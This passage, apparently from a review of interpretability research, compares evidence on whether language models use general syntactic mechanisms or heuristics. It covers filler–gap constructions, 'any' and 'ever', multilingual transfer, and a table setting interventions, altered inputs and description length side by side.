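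Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found a more serious problem when they repeated this kind of search in Pythia 1B. The resulting directions worked poorly on sentences with entirely new vocabulary, probably because the search had picked up features of the training sentences. Like parasite features, the directions had passed a swap test but were not a reliable guide to the mechanism.

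Ordinary activation patching, which has no map to train, gave consistent results on both old and new vocabulary. It also provided separate evidence for the original conclusion. Three attention heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried information from the filler to the verb in all the filler–gap constructions. Strengthening these heads' outputs generally made the model better at telling grammatical filler–gap sentences from ungrammatical ones. The model also improved at matching verbs to subjects across an intervening noun, and on the sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues had designed to defeat heuristics. The heads may therefore help the model follow sentence structure more generally.

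Kumon and Yanaka found no such shared mechanism for "any" and "ever", which are acceptable in some contexts ("No student has liked any") but not in others ("The student has liked any"). Different components mattered after negation, in conditionals and with superlatives. This might indicate a bag of heuristics, but linguists have also found it difficult to describe all these contexts with a single rule, so English may require several mechanisms here, as with irregular verbs.

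Later in 2026, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues extended the search for shared mechanisms to fifteen languages, testing four models, in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. Not every construction exists in every language. A direction that changed a verb from singular to plural in one language often did the same in another, and the effect was stronger between languages with similar grammar. In response to Kumon and Yanaka, they also tried new possible endings for the sentences, and transfer mostly remained above the controls. This result makes it less likely that the directions only encode particular words, but changing the endings is a milder test than replacing the whole vocabulary.

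The amount of sharing also depends on training. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) examined a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. They compared ordinary questions ("Who did the teacher like?") with the much rarer form "The author, the teacher liked". On a logarithmic scale, swaps within the same construction had effects of about 10 to 11, while swaps between constructions had effects of 6 to 8. The model had learned something the constructions share, but also had representations specific to each. After only 10 million words of training, the effects were weak.

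### When people's judgements are the standard

A mechanism can work for many constructions and still be a heuristic. For example, the rule "after a question word, expect a missing object" would handle many filler–gap sentences but wrongly allow "I know what she hates art and loves". Most people find that sentence odd, yet they accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which seems to have the same structure.

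*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared the predictions of 25 language models with people's ratings of 33 such phrases. The models tended to predict a gap more strongly in phrases that people found more acceptable, with correlations from 0.54 to 0.80. In three of the models, the researchers applied directions they had learned from ordinary filler–gap sentences. These directions had more effect on phrases where the model predicted a gap than on phrases where it didn't. The models therefore seem to use their usual filler–gap mechanism, which other parts of the sentence can block to varying degrees.

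This is better evidence of sensitivity to grammar than success on simple questions, because a crude rule about question words would fail here. But the ratings ran from 1 to 7, with no line between right and wrong. They can show how closely a model matches people's judgements, but no particular correlation makes its method a general algorithm.

### Degrees of understanding

These mixed results fit the view of Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand or merely use shallow patterns, because one model can contain mechanisms of many kinds. They suggest asking which mechanisms handle a given task, and distinguish three varieties of understanding:

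- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had an internal feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. OthelloGPT's internal board is an example, since editing it changes the moves that the model predicts.
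- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a compact circuit that generates them. Their main example is the transformer that learned to add modulo 113.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that heuristics remain alongside these mechanisms and can override them. They cite research in which a circuit processed the form of a logical argument correctly, but other mechanisms responded to whether its content was plausible. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model had no general method.

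Beckmann and Queloz's account is useful because it applies the question to one mechanism and one task at a time, but it is less helpful for deciding what to call a particular mechanism in language. They look for correct answers in new cases and a compact circuit as signs of principled understanding, and modular addition has a known standard for both. An *induction head*, one of their examples from language, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came next. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, the head makes "Jordan" more likely after the next "Michael". The circuit is compact and works even on random words, so it is a general method for copying. It is a heuristic for predicting text, though, because the next Michael might be Michael Jackson. Beckmann and Queloz agree that this circuit falls short of principled understanding.

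Critics of this approach doubt that internal evidence can support such labels. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods which match circuits and features to everyday psychological categories are too fragile, and that researchers should combine them with demanding tests of behaviour in many realistic contexts. The directions that stopped working with new vocabulary illustrate this fragility. But behaviour alone would have missed the circuit for logical form, so the objection is a better argument for using both kinds of evidence than for giving up on internal evidence.

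### The three criteria side by side

The table compares several cases on the three criteria proposed as substitutes for a known algorithm. The interventions column includes patching and removal as well as full tests of causal abstraction. A dash means none of these studies applied the criterion to that case.

| Case | Interventions | Altered or new inputs | Length of description | Do they agree? |
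|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113, small transformers | Values from the formula can replace the neurons' activations | Nearly all unseen pairs right | Fell as networks generalized | Yes, a general algorithm |
| Two-digit addition, Llama 3.1 8B | Swaps find a carry, but removing it does little harm | – | – | Interventions conflict |
| Database queries, model trained with descriptions | Passes 76% of pairs | Needs the description to answer | – | Yes, it uses the description |
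| Database queries, model trained without descriptions | Passes 59% of pairs | Much worse when given a description | – | No |
| Choosing the right name, Llama 3 8B | Stored position predicts which answers are right | 98% right, but 83% with Chinese names | – | Yes, errors occur when the mechanism fails |
| Filler–gap sentences, several models | Partly shared mechanism, but some trained directions fail on new words | Expectations partly follow people's ratings | – | Partly |
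| "Any" and "ever", Pythia 1B | No shared mechanism found | – | – | Only one applied |
| Inference between sentences, BERT | – | Usually under 10% right where the heuristics fail | – | Only one applied |
| Next-word prediction in general, GPT-2 | – | – | – | None applied |

The tests conflict most clearly on the database model trained without descriptions. It met the rules on most pairs, but including a description reduced its share of correct queries from 72.1% to 10.4%. The altered inputs are more convincing here because they show whether the model can use a description to get the right answer, while the rules mainly show that a word in the description affects the model.

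The length column is empty for every language task in the table. Bushnaq and colleagues came closest to measuring length, but they only counted the components a language model needed and didn't measure how complicated each component's computation was.
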